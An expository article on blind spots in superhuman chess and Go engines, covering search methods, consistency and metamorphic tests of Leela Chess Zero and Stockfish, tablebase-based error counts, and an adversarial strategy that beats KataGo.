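# Inconsistencies and blind spots in superhuman chess and Go engines

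## How engines judge a position, and what counts as an error

Chess and Go engines are programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. The strongest are superhuman, meaning they reliably beat the best human players under normal match conditions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and current chess engines are far stronger, as Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts had expected that to take at least another ten years, Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind both results.

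Superhuman engines still make errors. Some give different evaluations to positions that must have the same result, some misjudge endgames whose result is known for certain, and several Go engines lose to a strategy that an amateur could refute. Research on these failures often involves four engines. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are open-source chess engines, and KataGo is an open-source Go engine by David Wu. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Leela Chess Zero and KataGo follow its design.

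### The rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, and connected stones of one colour form a group that shares its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it against correct play, even while it is still on the board.

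A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also receives a bonus (komi), typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The half point rules out ties.

At the end of a Go game, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer Go mostly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board automatically without this step. A stone that any human would call dead can therefore stop the empty points around it from counting as territory.

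### The true value of a position

Neither game involves chance or hidden information, so every position has a true value: the result (win, draw or loss) if both sides play perfectly. The definition works backwards from finished games, whose results are known. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this step often enough would give the value of the opening position too.

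Perfect play in Go is out of computational reach because the game has about 10^172 possible positions, a figure cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). In chess, working backward from the end of the game has given exact values only for positions with at most seven pieces, which fill a database (a tablebase) of about 17 terabytes. Chess is widely believed to be a draw with perfect play from the opening position, but nobody has proved it.

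Engines therefore use an evaluation, a numerical estimate of the true value, on scales that differ between engines. Leela Chess Zero's runs from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (win). Stockfish's is in pawns, but the unit no longer has much to do with material. The Stockfish FAQ defines +1.0 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 as an almost certain draw. An evaluation of 0.3 on Leela's scale can never be exactly right, since no position has a true value of 0.3. It is a forecast, and small deviations in it are not very interesting. Most researchers who study engine errors look for large ones.

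### Alpha-beta search

Stockfish chooses a move by looking ahead and assuming the best reply at every step. Suppose White has two candidate moves, A and B. Black has two replies to A, which the engine evaluates at +0.8 and +0.3 from White's side. Black will pick the second, so A is worth +0.3. The first reply to B that the engine examines is worth −0.5. The engine can then skip the other replies to B, because this one already makes B worse than A, whatever the others are worth. Taking the best move for each side in turn is called minimax search, and skipping branches that provably cannot affect the choice is called alpha-beta search. The chosen move is as good, by the engine's own evaluations, as the one a full search would have found.

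The engine then repeats the whole procedure, going one half-move deeper each time, until time runs out. Safe skipping alone does not let it search very deep, so Stockfish also drops moves that merely look poor, searches other doubtful moves to a reduced depth, and follows forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. These cuts rest on assumptions that usually hold. One is that giving up a turn would be worse than making a move, which is false in *zugzwang*, where every available move does harm. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, at high depths version 15.1 follows on average about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. The cuts also cause Stockfish to overlook some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth, according to the same FAQ.

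At the end of each line, the engine runs a short extra search to play out any pending captures, then scores the resulting position with an evaluation function. For most of computer chess history, experts wrote this function by hand as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish introduced a small neural network for evaluation in August 2020 and, according to its *Syzygy tablebases* page, deleted the handwritten function three years later, when it was about 250 rating points weaker than the network.

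### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero looks at far fewer positions and relies on a much larger neural network to pick them. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as (**p**, v) = f(s), where s is a position, **p** gives a probability for each legal move, and v is an estimate of the result. The policy network produces **p** and the value network produces v. These were separate networks in the first versions of AlphaGo, before DeepMind merged them (DeepMind, 2017). In AlphaZero and KataGo they are two outputs, or "heads", of a single network. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes one further change, a value head with separate figures for win, draw and loss.

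The search builds a tree of positions, adding one at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At each position, it picks the move with the highest score, which combines the average value found behind that move so far, the policy network's probability for it, and how rarely the search has tried it. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position, has the network evaluate it, and includes the result in the average of every position along the path. Each such pass is called a visit (papers also use node, simulation or playout). After a fixed number of visits, often several hundred, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits.

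Suppose the policy network gives 60% to a quiet developing move and 5% to a sacrifice. Most early visits go to the quiet move. A few go to the sacrifice, and if the positions that follow look good, its average evaluation rises and the search visits it more often. If the policy network had given the sacrifice only 0.01%, a search of a few hundred visits might never have tried it, however good the resulting positions were.

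Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search also differ in how they pass evaluations back up the tree. Minimax passes up the value of the best reply, so one strong refutation among thirty harmless replies determines the move's value as soon as the search sees it. Monte Carlo tree search passes up an average, which falls only as more visits go to the refutation. Plaat describes how strange Monte Carlo tree search seemed to researchers used to minimax, because it deliberately leaves moves out. In practice it works very well. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the 2016 version of Stockfish, and lost none of the 100 match games that Silver and colleagues reported.

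### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and learns only from games against itself. For every move of such a game the tree search runs and yields a distribution of visits over the legal moves, π. The finished game yields a result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the value estimate matches the result of the game. The second is small when the policy network, without search, favours the same moves as the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats, in AlphaZero's case for 700,000 training steps. KataGo learns in much the same way. The main run that Wu reports took 19 days and 4.2 million games, and the later network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained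 on some 57 million games.

The value network is trained to predict who won after the engine played on against itself from a position, which is not always the position's true value. If both sides misplay a certain kind of position, the network is trained on misleading results. It also has no examples of positions that never come up in self-play.

### Ratings

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%.

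Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating on a scale of human professionals. The network alone, with no search, rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move it rated about 4,500, when the top human was at 3,845. They derived these ratings by chaining together results between several engines, one of which had beaten professionals 20–0, rather than from games against top humans. This method works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Even a rough estimate is hard to get for Stockfish, because a human would first have to score a few draws and wins against it.

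A rating summarises a player's results against the particular opponents in the pool, in the positions that arose in those games. Exploitability is how much a player loses, compared with perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Even a very high rating puts no useful limit on exploitability.

### Four ways to show that an engine is wrong

If no human can judge an engine's moves, its errors have to be identified against some other standard, and the best one available is a tablebase, a database of solved positions. Where the tablebase gives a draw and the engine's evaluation amounts to a certain win, the engine is wrong, and the position, the size of the error and the right answer are all known. But tablebases cover only positions with up to seven pieces, which arise late in the endgame, and full-size Go has nothing comparable. When Stockfish has access to a tablebase, it uses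 it to discard every move that gives away a win or a draw, so a test of the engine's own judgement has to run without one.

A deeper search or a stronger engine can check any position. If it finds a forced checkmate against every defence, that is a proof. If it only returns a different score, that is another estimate, probably a better one. When the same engine searches longer, it applies the same evaluation function at the end of longer lines, so a misjudgement in that function may well survive. Using another engine also helps less than one might hope. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 19, a strong Leela network rescored all of the training positions, hundreds of billions of them, so agreement between Stockfish and Leela is not quite independent confirmation.

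When an engine loses from a won position, it must have played a losing move somewhere along the way. The final score establishes the loss without relying on an evaluation, but it can be difficult to know that the position was won and to find the losing move. A defeat alone doesn't prove that the loser made an error, because in Go with a half-point komi, one colour is theoretically lost from the empty board.

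Wang and colleagues were able to identify the losing move in one case. They trained an adversary, a program meant only to exploit one particular engine, against KataGo playing without search. KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games, each time by passing while stones that a human would have called dead still stood in its territory. After its last move before the end, its value head estimated the chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. When they barred KataGo from passing early, it won all 1,600 test games against the same adversary, which is good evidence that the pass was the losing move.

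The remaining kind of evidence needs no outside authority. Two evaluations by the same engine can contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for a relation P between inputs, which a person can verify, and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds for some inputs, Q must hold for the true answers. An engine f is consistent if, for all inputs,

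P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A single counterexample shows that at least one of the outputs involved is wrong, even if nobody knows any of the true answers.

A forced move in chess is a simple example. If White is in check and has exactly one legal move, playing it cannot change the result, so the positions before and after must have the same true value. Here P is "the second position follows from the first by the only legal move", and Q is "both have the same value for White". Suppose an engine that scores positions from −1 to 1 gives White 0.6 before the move and 0.1 after it. The two scores estimate the same value but differ by 0.5, so at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more, whatever the true value is.

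The check does not show which of the two is wrong. Nor does passing it show that an engine is right, since a program that returned 0 for every position would always be consistent. Fluri and colleagues accept that they will miss consistent errors. They mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error. The method also depends on P implying Q. In the forced-move case, the rules of chess guarantee this. For some of the Go positions that researchers have tested in a similar way, the claim rests on the judgement of a human expert or a stronger engine, which a sceptic can dispute.

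## Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish on equivalent chess positions

The forced-move check is one of four that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela Chess Zero. The other three compare a position with its rotations and reflections, with a copy in which the players have swapped sides, and with the position after the engine's recommended move. All four checks found contradictions. Most are small, but in a few cases Leela rates one player as ahead in one position and the other player as ahead in a position that must have the same result.

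### Why the evaluations must agree

A forced move cannot change the result. Leela scores every position from the perspective of the player to move, so its evaluation after a forced move should be the negative of its evaluation before. If Leela gives White 0.6 before the move, it should give Black −0.6 after it.

A chess position without pawns or castling rights keeps its true value when the board is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected from left to right, from top to bottom or across either diagonal. Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights follow the same rules however the board is turned or reflected, so every legal move has an equivalent in the new position. Pawns break this symmetry because they only move forwards, and castling (a joint move of king and rook) breaks it because both pieces must be on their original squares.

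Exchanging the colours turns any position into an equivalent one. White and Black swap pieces, castling rights and the turn to move, and the board flips from top to bottom so that pawns still move forwards. The rules treat the two colours alike except that White starts the game, and that advantage is already part of the position. The player to move therefore has the same prospects on both boards.

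The positions before and after the engine's recommended move are equivalent in a slightly looser sense. Under perfect play, a position has the same value before and after the best move, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same if it recommends that move. If it recommends a worse one, the true values may differ, but then the engine has chosen a bad move. A large jump in the evaluation reveals an error either way. Leela's evaluation of a position is also its evaluation of the best move it has found there, so this check compares two estimates of the position after the move, from searches that start one half-move apart.

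### Leela's failure rates

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games in the Caissabase database. They counted a position as a middlegame if it came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board, more than five of them neither pawns nor kings. The rotations and reflections required positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random. Each has eight pieces, one more than tablebases cover, and both sides have the same four. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.

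Leela searched every position with 400 visits. The researchers chose settings that make the engine practically deterministic, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences. The table gives the share of positions for which the two evaluations, on the scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than each threshold.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
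|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colours exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluation q on this scale is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. With a draw counted as half a point, the expected score is (q + 1)/2, so a difference of 0.5 in evaluation amounts to 25 percentage points of expected score. The probability of winning also depends on d, the probability of a draw:

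p(win) = ½(q + 1 − d).

If Leela's draw probability d is 30% on both boards and its evaluation q is 0.1 on one and 0.6 on the other, its winning probability is 40% on the first and 65% on the second. If d also differs between the boards, the gap in winning probability can be larger or smaller than half the gap in q. In one published example, rotating or mirroring a position changes the winning probability by 69 percentage points.

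The first column of the table is not very interesting, since 0.05 is only 2.5 percentage points of expected score. The column for 0.5 contains about 180 of the pawnless positions and 120 of the recommended moves. If the two evaluations differ by more than 1.0, they must have opposite signs, because each lies between −1 and 1.

The rows are hard to compare because a pawnless position counts as a failure if any of seven transformations produces the difference, whereas the other checks make a single comparison. The very low rates for exchanged colours are probably due to the network's input format. AlphaZero's network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, and if Leela's does the same, exchanging the colours barely changes the input.

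### A recommended move that loses

One of the failures comes from a master-level game. Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and put Black's probability of winning at 68%. After Fluri and colleagues played the move, Leela lowered that probability to 0%, because the move allows White to checkmate.

The formula above gives q = 0.36 + d for Black when the winning probability is 68%. The draw probability d can be at most 0.32, so the first evaluation lay between 0.36 and 0.68. If Black has no chance of winning, q is at most 0, and if Black is certain to lose, q is −1. The evaluation therefore fell by at least 0.36, and by at least 1.36 if the second search found a forced mate.

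The difference probably comes from how Monte Carlo tree search distributes its visits. The first search divided 400 visits among all of Black's plausible moves, then divided Re8's share among White's replies. If the policy network gave the mating reply a low probability, few visits reached it, and the average evaluation of Re8 stayed high. The second search started with White to move and could use all 400 visits on White's replies.

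Consistency checks normally don't show which of two evaluations is wrong. In this case, the mating opportunity suggests that the first one was, and the error would have affected play because Leela preferred Re8. Jumps of more than 0.5 after a recommended move occurred in about one position in 3,300. If those positions were typical of Leela's games, such a jump would occur about once in eighty games of 40 moves.

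### Breeding positions that fail

Leela is consistent on most randomly sampled positions, so for the rotation check Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidate positions from the best ones found so far. The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, not access to the network's internals.

Each run starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions. The algorithm scores each position by how much rotating the board by 180 degrees changes Leela's evaluation. It selects high-scoring positions, pairs them at random and exchanges some pieces within each pair. For example, if both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the knights and bishops may trade places. The algorithm then alters each new board slightly by moving a piece to another square, rotating the board, changing whose move it is, or replacing one piece with another for both players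 so that the material stays equal. It restarts from new random boards after at most 20 generations and stops once it has examined 50,000 positions. Leela used 1,600 visits in this experiment.

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, range of three runs | 8.5–8.9% | 3.7–3.8% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

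The paper reports that the genetic algorithm finds up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The exact factor is unreliable because the counts are small (0.01% of 50,000 positions is five). Only one of the three runs found a difference above 1.0, and random sampling found none at this number of visits.

The genetic algorithm finds fewer differences above 0.05, which is odd because that column includes all the larger ones. Fluri and colleagues do not explain this. The comparison may be uneven, because the algorithm checks a single rotation, whereas the main experiment gave each random position seven chances to fail. The bred positions are also related to one another, so a hundred failures may reflect only a few distinct weaknesses. Still, the result shows that large failures are concentrated in certain kinds of position, and that someone who can only query the engine can find them.

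### The same checks on Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues repeated the four checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its neural network and once with the handwritten evaluation function that the project has since deleted. To match the engines in strength, they adjusted how many positions Stockfish searched until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela with 400 visits. That took about 81,000 positions per move with the network and 4.1 million with the handwritten function.

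Stockfish's evaluations in pawns are awkward to compare, because +2 and −2 differ by as much as +2 and +6, although the first pair is a likely win and a likely loss and the second is two likely wins. The researchers therefore used Stockfish's own formula to convert its scores into probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and computed q from those. The table shows how often the resulting values of q differed by more than 0.5.

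| Check | Neural network, 81,000 positions searched | Handwritten function, 4.1 million | Handwritten function, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Colours exchanged | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

These rates are far higher than Leela's, but they do not show that Stockfish is less consistent, because Stockfish's formula returns a winning probability of 100% as soon as the advantage is large enough, while Leela returns 1 or −1 only for a forced checkmate. If one board looks almost won and its equivalent looks only somewhat better, Leela might return 0.9 and 0.45, and Stockfish 1 and 0.45. The difference is then above 0.5 for Stockfish but not for Leela. Fluri and colleagues also take the many extreme differences as evidence that Stockfish's winning probabilities are poorly calibrated.

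Comparing the consistency checks within one engine is safer. Leela fails least often when the colours are swapped, with 0.4% of differences above 0.05. For Stockfish with its neural network, 25.0% of differences exceed 0.05 when the colours are swapped, nearly the same as for recommended moves (25.6%) and well above the 7.5% for rotations and reflections.

The handwritten function looks more consistent than the neural network that replaced it, but its search was also fifty times as large. When the researchers cut that search to 81,000 positions, the function's failure rates rose to about the network's level or higher. They take this as slight evidence that search size matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

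### Metamorphic tests and their replication

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. In 2023, Manuel Méndez and three colleagues applied it to Stockfish 15 in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. Their dataset had more than 40,000 positions, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025). It mixed random positions, endgames, checkmate problems and positions from real games. Stockfish searched to a depth of ten half-moves.

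Méndez and colleagues exchanged the colours, reflected boards from left to right, reflected pawnless boards across a diagonal, and compared evaluations after the recommended move. Left-to-right reflection works even with pawns, because they keep their direction, as long as neither side can castle. The researchers also replaced a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, and expected the evaluation not to get worse. That expectation can be wrong in some endgames, where a rook would win but a queen would cause stalemate. Even so, this test produced very few violations.

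Since small differences are unavoidable, a pair of evaluations x and y counted as a violation only if the absolute difference |x − y| and the relative difference |x − y|/(|x| + |y|) both exceeded their tolerances. The relative tolerance prevents a change from +10 to +11 pawns from counting as much as a change from 0 to +1.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated and extended the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025). With the original data, engine and depth, they obtained nearly the same results. When they swapped the colours, 30.9% of positions exceeded tight tolerances (a tenth of a pawn and 0.05), and 10.5% exceeded loose ones (a full pawn and 0.5).

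Martin and colleagues objected mainly to the search depth of ten half-moves, or five moves by each side, which a club player can manage. All four titled players they interviewed considered it insufficient, and one called depth 30 the minimum for serious preparation. They expected the violations to fade with deeper search, but on the original dataset they did not. At depths of 15 and 20, violations after exchanging the colours became more frequent, by an average of 6.9 percentage points over the tolerances, while those after reflection fell by less than two points.

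Results differed for realistic positions. In 21,000 positions from Lichess games played by amateurs and grandmasters, reflecting the board left to right led to violations in 3.4% of cases on average at a search depth of 20. Above a tolerance of 0.3 pawns, the rate was close to zero. Stockfish 16 did somewhat better than Stockfish 15, but the overall result was the same.

Martin and colleagues also found a cause that Méndez and colleagues had suspected. Stockfish lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order before searching them, and reflecting the board does not reflect this order. Plain alpha-beta search would return the same value in any order. With Stockfish's additional cuts, the value can change with the order, because the search depth for a move depends partly on how early the move comes up.

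To test the idea, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish so that it took corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this removed the difference in 95% of the random positions that had one, and in about two thirds of such Lichess positions. At depth 20, it removed the difference in only 10% of the random positions and 5% of the Lichess positions, although about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. In many of the largest remaining differences, Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board but not on its mirror image. That happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions. Using the same move order fixed about half of these cases. The researchers could not explain the rest, but judging from a sample, one side was already far ahead.

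The replication concludes that the inconsistencies result from how modern engines search and are not a bug. Making the move order symmetrical would take extra time without making the engines meaningfully stronger. For people who analyse real games at depth 30, the replication makes the original findings much less alarming. But when an arbitrary move order leads an engine to evaluate two equivalent positions differently, at least one of the evaluations is still wrong.

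The paper's claim that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on 200 realistic positions, each searched for 15 minutes. In one of the paper's examples, a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 gave consistent evaluations at every depth from 12 to 19. A search that ended there would have suggested that the violations stop from depth 12 onward. At depth 20, however, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns on the original board, but gave Black, who had White's position on the other board, an advantage of 2.17. The evaluations were consistent again at depth 21, inconsistent at 22 and 24, and then consistent from 25 to 30, where the plot ends.

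### Objections to the checks

The same arrangement of pieces can have different true values depending on a move counter and the game's earlier positions, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when a position occurs for the third time. Hu and colleagues point out that the standard notation for chess positions (FEN) includes the counters but no history. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, whose network takes the preceding positions as part of its input, so a missing history could shift Leela's evaluation.

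Fluri and colleagues do not discuss the effect of move history. It may explain some small differences after a forced or recommended move, where one of the two positions has a predecessor that the other lacks. It cannot explain differences on the synthetic boards, which have no history in either orientation. In an ordinary middlegame, the draw rules seldom affect the result, so a large change in evaluation caused by missing history would itself be an error.

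Some small changes in evaluation are unavoidable in the recommended-move check, because every evaluation must reach −1, 0 or 1 by the end of the game. Fluri and colleagues estimate this drift at around 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and do not count it as a failure. With 40 half-moves left, it is 0.025. Drift may explain part of the 19.5% above 0.05, but not a jump of 0.5. It does not affect the checks that turn the board or swap the colours, because no move is made.

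The synthetic positions, with eight pieces, no pawns and identical material scattered at random, would hardly ever arise in a game. The replication shows that such data can exaggerate a problem, because Stockfish violated the relations much less often on positions from real games. The 20.2% for rotations and reflections is therefore not an error rate in play. In the other three checks, which do not have this weakness, Fluri and colleagues found failures in positions that strong human players had reached.

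The criticism about shallow search also applies to the experiments by Fluri and colleagues. At the speeds of the 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, 400 visits would take 5 milliseconds, and Stockfish would search 81,000 positions in about 1 millisecond. Fluri and colleagues reply that Leela is already superhuman with 400 visits, so these are a superhuman player's errors, even if the engine is not at its best. More visits reduce the failure rates, but slowly.

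### Newer versions

Hu and colleagues tested language models as chess evaluators, using Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10 to confirm that their pairs of positions were equivalent. Earlier tests had shown that Stockfish can evaluate equivalent positions differently at this depth, so they discarded rotated or reflected pairs if its two evaluations differed by more than 0.8 pawns, or its two winning probabilities by more than five points. They filtered the pairs as a precaution and did not set out to measure Stockfish's inconsistency. Because the filter relied on depth 10, it is open to the same criticism as the original metamorphic tests.

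The failure rates in this section are for Stockfish 15, 15.1 and 16 and Leela 0.29. Stockfish has since been updated, and *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) measures other chess engines against Stockfish 18. It would be interesting to repeat the colour-exchange check with newer versions, because the two engines differed most on it in relative terms.

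## Counting chess errors with endgame tablebases and second engines

Consistency checks miss any error that an engine makes consistently, so the failure rates Fluri and colleagues measured are lower bounds on how often Leela is wrong. For endgames with few pieces, researchers can count errors directly by comparing the engine with a tablebase.

### Building a tablebase

A program that builds a tablebase first lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move, then applies the definition of true value repeatedly. The first pass finds the wins in one half-move, the second finds the losses in two, and each later pass adds positions one half-move further from mate. When a pass adds no positions, all unmarked positions are draws, since neither player can force mate from them.

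A capture or promotion leads to a position in a different table. When a pawn becomes a queen, king and pawn against king turns into king and queen against king, so the program needs the table for the second endgame before it can finish the table for the first.

The whole procedure is quick for small endgames. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) counts 175,168 legal positions for king and rook against king, and 144,508 for king and queen against king. The stronger side can force mate from all of them, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. An exact table is also a stricter test than a series of games. One of the paper's hand-derived networks mated with king and rook from 61.79% of positions against a particular search-based defender, but could force mate against every defence from only 8.66%.

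Tablebases grow very fast with each extra piece. King, queen and rook against king and queen has only five pieces but about 122 million distinct legal positions. The current limit is seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebase, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess.

### What counts as a mistake

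In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with a tablebase in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They tested every position in which a mistake was possible, meaning that the legal moves led to at least two different results. There were 20.7 million such positions, counting mirror images once.

A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delays a win counts as correct. An engine could therefore make no progress in a won position and draw under the fifty-move rule without making a mistake by this definition. Haque and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

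Their count also covers only moves, which can be right even when the evaluation is wrong. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, Dietrich Kappe describes a Leela-type network that he trained only on endgames. It scored drawn endgames at around 2.5, presumably in pawns. The scores fell to about 0.2 after he gave a tenth of the starting positions a random count towards the fifty-move limit. These are one developer's rough figures, but a score of 2.5 for a drawn position is a large error, and a count of bad moves would miss it as long as the engine's moves kept the draw.

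### Leela's mistakes with three and four pieces

Haque and colleagues used version 0.27 of Leela with a network from early 2021. They had it play one move from each position, first using the policy network's top-ranked move without search, then after a search. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endgames. The figures for 1,600 visits come from Haque's longer master's thesis (2021), also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*.

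| Endgame | Positions | Network alone | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
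| All six | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 |

The network alone made a mistake in 0.23% of these positions, or about one in 430. With 1,600 visits, the rate was about one in 232,000. In the three-piece endgames, the network alone made five mistakes in 54,031 positions, and 400 visits removed them all.

Pawn against pawn is the hardest of the six endgames for both the network (0.44%) and the search, probably because both pawns may promote and a single tempo can decide the race. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, but the network alone misplays about 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

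The same pattern appeared when Haque and colleagues sorted positions by "decision depth", which is the number of half-moves to mate in a won position, or the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow in a drawn one. The network did worst at depths with few positions, including some very short ones, so its errors did not simply increase with the length of the mate. They suspect that too few such positions appear in the network's training, but they used the number of positions in the tablebase as a stand-in and didn't count how often each kind occurs in Leela's self-play games.

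A shallow search corrects most mistakes, regardless of which move the network rates highest. A few mistakes remained after a shallow search in endgames with a queen on each side or a queen against a pawn.

Training matters at least as much as search in these figures. An early network from the same training run, with a self-play rating of 1,717 compared with 3,062 for the later one, failed in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.39% with 1,600 visits. The later network's error rate was below 0.39% even without search.

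### When search overrules a correct network

In 19 of the four-piece positions, the network alone picked a correct move, but searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits all replaced it with a mistake. Search therefore introduced at least 19 of the 89 mistakes made at 1,600 visits.

One example is a pawn race. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and White is to move. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins. Both sides promote, White first, and White then wins Black's queen with three checks, the last of which is a skewer through the black king. Moving the white king to b3 only draws.

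The policy network slightly preferred the pawn move (35.6% against 34.8% for the king move), but the value network slightly preferred the position after the king move (0.146 against 0.105). The policy network's influence on the search fades as a move collects visits, so a persistent error in the value network eventually outweighs a correct policy network. Here, the search had to reach the skewer, 15 half-moves ahead, before the values in the lines after the pawn move rose above 0.99. That happened at about 2,200 visits, and from 2,700 visits Leela played the winning pawn move.

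Haque found a more persistent error in a five-piece position. White has a king, queen and rook against a king and queen, and is in check. Two moves win. The network chose one of them, and the search kept that choice for its first 36 visits. From the 37th to the 80,187th visit, the search preferred moves that only draw, and then it settled on the other winning move. Leela's training games use 800 visits per move, so the search needed about 100 times as many to return to a winning move.

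Far more often, the policy network prefers the wrong move and search corrects it. In one queen ending, the policy network gave a drawing move a probability of 10.7% and a winning move 9.7%, but the value network rated the resulting positions at 0.007 and 0.348 respectively. The search needed only a few visits to switch to the winning move.

### Five pieces and other networks

Haque also tested a 1% sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, including 830,716 in which a mistake was possible. The network alone erred in 1.86% of these. The rate fell to 0.086% with a search of 400 visits and 0.028% with 1,600. Long wins were not always difficult. In the position with the longest win in the table, 131 half-moves from mate, Leela's network picked a winning move immediately and the search kept that choice throughout.

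In Haque's figures, the error rate of the network alone rises from 0.009% with three pieces to 0.23% with four and 1.86% with five. This trend can't safely be extended to a full board, because the five-piece figure comes from a single endgame, which she chose partly because it contains difficult positions. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested other endgames in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* and found a much smaller rise. Adding up their counts gives Leela's network an error rate of 0.88% with four pieces and 1.69% with five. For Stockfish 15.1, the rates are 1.48% and 1.63%.

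These rates are not directly comparable with Haque's, because Sadmine and colleagues also included positions in which no mistake was possible. They set both engines to a rating of 2,850, the highest rating that could be set in Stockfish. If they used Stockfish's option for limiting strength, which makes it sometimes choose weaker moves, that option caused some of its mistakes. Stockfish has no policy network, so its "policy" is presumably the move leading to the position that its evaluation network scores highest.

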